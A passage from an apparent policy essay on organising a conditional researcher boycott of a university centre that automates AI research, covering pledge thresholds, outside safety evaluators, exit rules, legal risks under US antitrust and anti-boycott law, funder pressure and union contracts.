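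Students at the university should keep their references, research visits and co-authors, even if their supervisor joins the centre. Otherwise the boycott could mainly hurt people who had no part in the decision, as happened in Russia. Staff without permanent jobs should be free to refuse, but nobody should press them to sign or count them towards the threshold. Signatories should remain free to test the centre's systems and report faults, because a boycott that drove away safety researchers could make the project more dangerous.

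The university could exploit these exemptions, because students and postdocs would do much of the centre's work and managers could call almost any experiment safety research. The organisers could limit the safety exemption to work whose results the researcher is free to publish, and appoint three people to settle doubtful cases within two weeks. The publication condition would exclude some useful confidential work.

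### Set the threshold by what the centre needs

The missile defence pledge left the programme with plenty of applicants, so the organisers should work out how many refusals would leave the centre short of staff. The centre needs 12 of the 40 qualified professors, so it can't open as planned if 29 refuse. If one signatory in ten is likely to break the promise, the threshold should be 33 signatures, since nine-tenths of 33 is just over 29. If a third are likely to break it, no threshold would be high enough, because the organisers would need 44 signatures from only 40 professors.

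Even 33 is ambitious, because it is 83% of the group, a larger share than the missile defence pledge reached among physicists at Illinois or Princeton. The university could also recruit elsewhere, so the organisers may want a second threshold of, say, 200 outside specialists who promise not to take the jobs. However, a pledge that must meet both thresholds is less likely to take effect.

A smaller group may be enough if its members have scarce skills. If only five of the 40 know how to run agents on this scale, their refusal could delay the centre more than a refusal by the other 35. A trusted third party should keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, so that nobody has to commit publicly before the others.

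### Choose who checks, and how often

The university and the boycotters should agree on an evaluator who hasn't signed the boycott pledge and doesn't work for the company. The evaluator would inspect the centre before its first experiment, every three months after that, and whenever it gave its agents a more capable model or more freedom to act. The evaluator, not the centre, would choose which experiments to examine and which staff to interview in private. This would avoid a problem that foreign psychiatrists had when visiting the Soviet Union, where for years they met mainly colleagues the state had chosen.

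Suppose an outside evaluator costs the university $1 million a year, a tenth of what the company pays it annually. The university should set aside the full $5 million for five years at the start, so that it can't respond to a bad report by cutting the evaluator's budget. The company may still object to showing an outsider its trade secrets. The evaluator could agree to keep technical details confidential while remaining free to report a failed test or a refusal of access. A fast-moving project could go wrong between visits, and permanent access would cost more.

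### Say how the boycott ends

The boycott should end one week after the evaluator confirms that the signed contract contains the promised clauses and that the centre has provided the access. Signatories with other complaints about the company could still avoid it, but not as part of the boycott. The Allied scientists who shunned their German colleagues after 1918 gave them no way to end that boycott. A clear exit rule avoids this problem, but it also prevents the organisers from using the same boycott to ask for more.

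The refusal should resume automatically if the evaluator loses access at any time during the five-year contract. The organisers then won't have to start again if the company withdraws its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. However, a five-year commitment will put off people who might want to work for the company later.

The organisers also need to decide how the boycott will end if it fails. Many signatories of the open-ended Elsevier boycott eventually broke their promise, and a boycott that fades away can leave a few conscientious people making the sacrifice alone. But a fixed end date helps the target, which can wait for it. If the boycott costs the university $1 million a month and the centre is worth $15 million to it, a boycott that must end after 12 months costs at most $12 million, so the president should wait. A vote every six months on whether to continue would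 leave her less certain of when the boycott will end, although a close vote would show her that support was weakening.

The organisers don't have to wait for the vote to see that the boycott is in trouble. The table lists some early signs.

| Early sign | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The centre fills its posts on time | Signatories are easy to replace | Approach the few specialists it still lacks, or stop |
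| More signatories ask for exceptions | Refusing costs them more than they expected | Find them other funding or narrow the refusal |
| Students report losses and managers don't | The pressure falls on the wrong people | Widen the exemptions |
| The university offers an ethics board instead | It hopes to repair its image cheaply | Reject the offer publicly and repeat the demand |
| Signatories disagree about whether an offer is enough | The demand was unclear | Let the evaluator decide |
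| The company advertises the same jobs at its own offices | The work is moving | Compare the risks there with those at the university |

### What American law allows

One of the most effective conditional boycotts on record was illegal. In 1983, about 100 private lawyers handled most of the cases in which Washington, D.C., paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. They earned at most $30 an hour, and in September about 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Hardly anyone else could do the work. Within ten days, officials feared that the courts would collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35.

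The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, then took action against the lawyers and won in the U.S. Supreme Court (*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn*, 1990). The court held that the boycott was illegal "per se", so the FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had power over the market, and that their good cause was no defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier sided with Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who began boycotting white merchants in 1966 to win racial equality. A state court had ordered the participants to pay about $1.25 million, but *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) reversed this, holding that the Constitution protects the nonviolent parts of a political boycott. In the lawyers' case, the Court explained that the Claiborne boycotters had "sought no special advantage for themselves", while the lawyers wanted higher fees.

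Researchers who demand a safety evaluation seem closer to the Claiborne boycotters, if they don't stand to gain from it. Anyone who hopes to be the paid evaluator, or who runs a centre that competes for the same grants, should stay out of the campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the Claiborne boycotters were customers, whereas researchers would be withholding professional services, as the lawyers did. Fox (2025) argues in *Collective Action and the Lawyers Take Antitrust Off the Table* that the Supreme Court may now be ready to give political boycotts more latitude, but that they remain risky under existing precedent.

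A threshold pledge could add to the antitrust risk. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026) summarises an argument by two of the law firm's lawyers that a joint refusal by buyers should count as a group boycott only if each buyer's refusal depends on the others refusing. Under a threshold pledge, each signatory's refusal does depend on others refusing. But the lawyers would also limit the rule to boycotts that shield somebody from competition, which this boycott would not do, and they were writing about buyers, not people who supply their expertise.

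Companies and universities should not join the boycott as institutions. Felstead warns that a court could treat an agreement between AI companies to pause as an illegal limit on output, and that the commitments and checks needed to make the agreement work would also help prove it existed. Safety may not be an adequate defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Boycotters should also be wary of demanding that rival companies agree to pause together, because the legal risk might lead the companies' lawyers to advise against it.

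Even a weak lawsuit can shut down a small organisation. The social media company X sued GARM, an advertising-industry group, in August 2024 over an alleged boycott by advertisers. GARM closed within weeks (The Next Web, *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*). A judge dismissed the case, but not until March 2026.

The government has pursued similar claims. In April 2026 the FTC accused large advertising agencies of colluding on common standards for which websites were fit to carry advertisements. The six biggest agencies it pursued are all now under orders that restrict such agreements. Because they settled, their cases don't establish whether such agreements are illegal, and agencies compete for business in a way that professors mostly don't. Organisers should still find a lawyer before they publish a pledge.

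State anti-boycott laws mostly concern Israel. Dozens of states have laws like Arkansas's, which requires companies seeking state contracts to certify that they aren't boycotting Israel. A federal appeals court upheld the Arkansas law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Bernstein 2024, *Deeply Embedded*). FIRE's *Arkansas Times LP v. Waldrip*, which criticises the ruling, says the appeals court read the Claiborne decision as protecting activities that support a boycott but not the refusal to buy. On that reading, a state might also be able to penalise contractors for boycotting AI companies.

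Florida extended its anti-boycott law in 2025 to cover academic boycotts of Israel by universities and their departments, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1678* (2025). The definition of a boycott quoted in Akin's *SB 1678* (2025) includes refusing to deal with businesses that operate in Israel, as many technology companies do, but only if the refusal is "in a discriminatory manner". A boycott over safety testing should therefore fall outside the definition, especially if people sign as individuals and not for their departments.

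Signing could also put researchers' grants at risk. In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health's (NIH) *Notice of Civil Rights Term and Condition of Award* (2025) barred grantees from any "discriminatory prohibited boycott", which the university association AAU presumed to mean a boycott of Israel. NIH withdrew the notice in June, but it shows that such a condition can appear quickly. NIH's *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award* (2025) also lets the agency end new grants that no longer serve its priorities, as far as the law allows. A government that wanted the centre built might try to use that power against signatories.

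Employment contracts also limit what academics can refuse to do. A professor can usually turn down a new collaboration, but not her assigned teaching or work she has already promised under a grant. The pledge should therefore cover only new, optional work.

EU competition rules apply to people and organisations engaged in economic activity, so they are unlikely to cover professors who decline unpaid collaboration, though they could cover paid consultants. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that France had violated activists' freedom of expression by convicting them for urging shoppers to boycott Israeli goods. But workers in Britain and Germany have little legal protection if they strike for a political aim, so boycotters there should refuse only optional work.

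### What a funder can do

A funder can put far more pressure on a university than its professors can, as Congress did with Confucius Institutes. American universities ran these centres for Chinese language and culture with Chinese partners. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 96 of them in December 2018. A law passed that year restricted defence money for Chinese-language programmes at universities that hosted an institute, and a later law extended the restriction to any defence funding from October 2023. Fewer than five institutes were still open by July 2023, according to GAO's *With Nearly All U.S. Confucius Institutes Closed* (2023).

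GAO surveyed universities that had closed their institutes since 2019, and 74 of the 88 replied. Forty-five said the possible loss of federal money had contributed to the decision "to a great extent", and ten said the same about their reputation. Most had not changed their minds about the institutes, since 59 had no concern about spying or other security threats. Some had received $125,000 to $250,000 for their institute, whereas the Defense Department offered more than $400,000 for language training. Universities may find it easier to cite money than to admit to a security problem, but most closed their institutes before the broader restriction took effect, which is consistent with trying to protect their funding.

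The condition was large and easy to check, because an institute is either open or closed. But it gave universities little reason to make their institutes safer. Thirteen universities applied for the waivers that the first law allowed, but the Defense Department had granted none by July 2023. Nearly all the universities had already denied the institutes' visiting staff any authority on campus, but this did not keep the institutes open.

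Closing the institutes also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Forty-one universities reported fewer cultural programmes, and 30 reported fewer resources for learning Chinese. Yet 43 kept a partnership with the Chinese university that had been their partner in the institute, although some of these relationships had weakened. The Defense Department was also still checking for institutes that met the legal definition but used another name.

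A research agency could similarly refuse grants to any university that automates AI research without an approved outside evaluator. The university should be able to keep its grants by admitting the evaluator, so that it has a reason to improve the project. The threat of losing grants would probably influence the university's president more than 33 professors could. The company would be harder to influence because it could do the work in its own offices without the agency's money.

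### Rules that bind more firmly

A union contract can protect people who would never sign a pledge. The Rutgers faculty union proposed a contract article on technology in late April 2026, according to Paris, who sits on the union's executive council. It would give staff more say over the technology they use, limit surveillance and make the university more open about its systems. Management had not replied by 11 June, but unions at the City University of New York and the University of Michigan had already won some protections.

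A union contract at the invented university could say that nobody has to work on automated AI research without an outside evaluator, and that nobody can lose pay or promotion for declining. This would make refusing much less risky for researchers. American law also exempts most union bargaining over working conditions from antitrust rules. But the union may have to wait years for the next contract and give up something else to get the clause. Management may also refuse to bargain over which research the university does.

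The university could instead change its rules on sponsored research. Many American universities already refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, and the staff who check for this could also check that a contract provides for an outside evaluator. Free-riding would be much less of a problem, because a professor couldn't accept the money without the university's signature. But a faculty senate might need a year to pass the rule, which is too late for a contract due in six months. The company could also choose a university without such a rule, much as contracts moved from Stanford to SRI after Stanford banned classified research.

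A code of conduct shared by many universities would leave a boycotted company fewer other universities to work with. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by 16 researchers and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, recommends developing codes of professional practice for work with industry and giving researchers access to lawyers. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* explains that individual researchers may be in a weak position when dealing with powerful technology companies. The declaration also calls on companies to let staff and contributors speak openly about company policies, and on mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

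More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration, but it leaves others to write the codes and sets no penalty for ignoring them. A code would have more force if universities included its terms in their contracts with companies, or if funders required universities to do so. A professor at the joint centre could then rely on her contract to refuse an experiment that nobody had evaluated, without first finding 32 colleagues to refuse with her.
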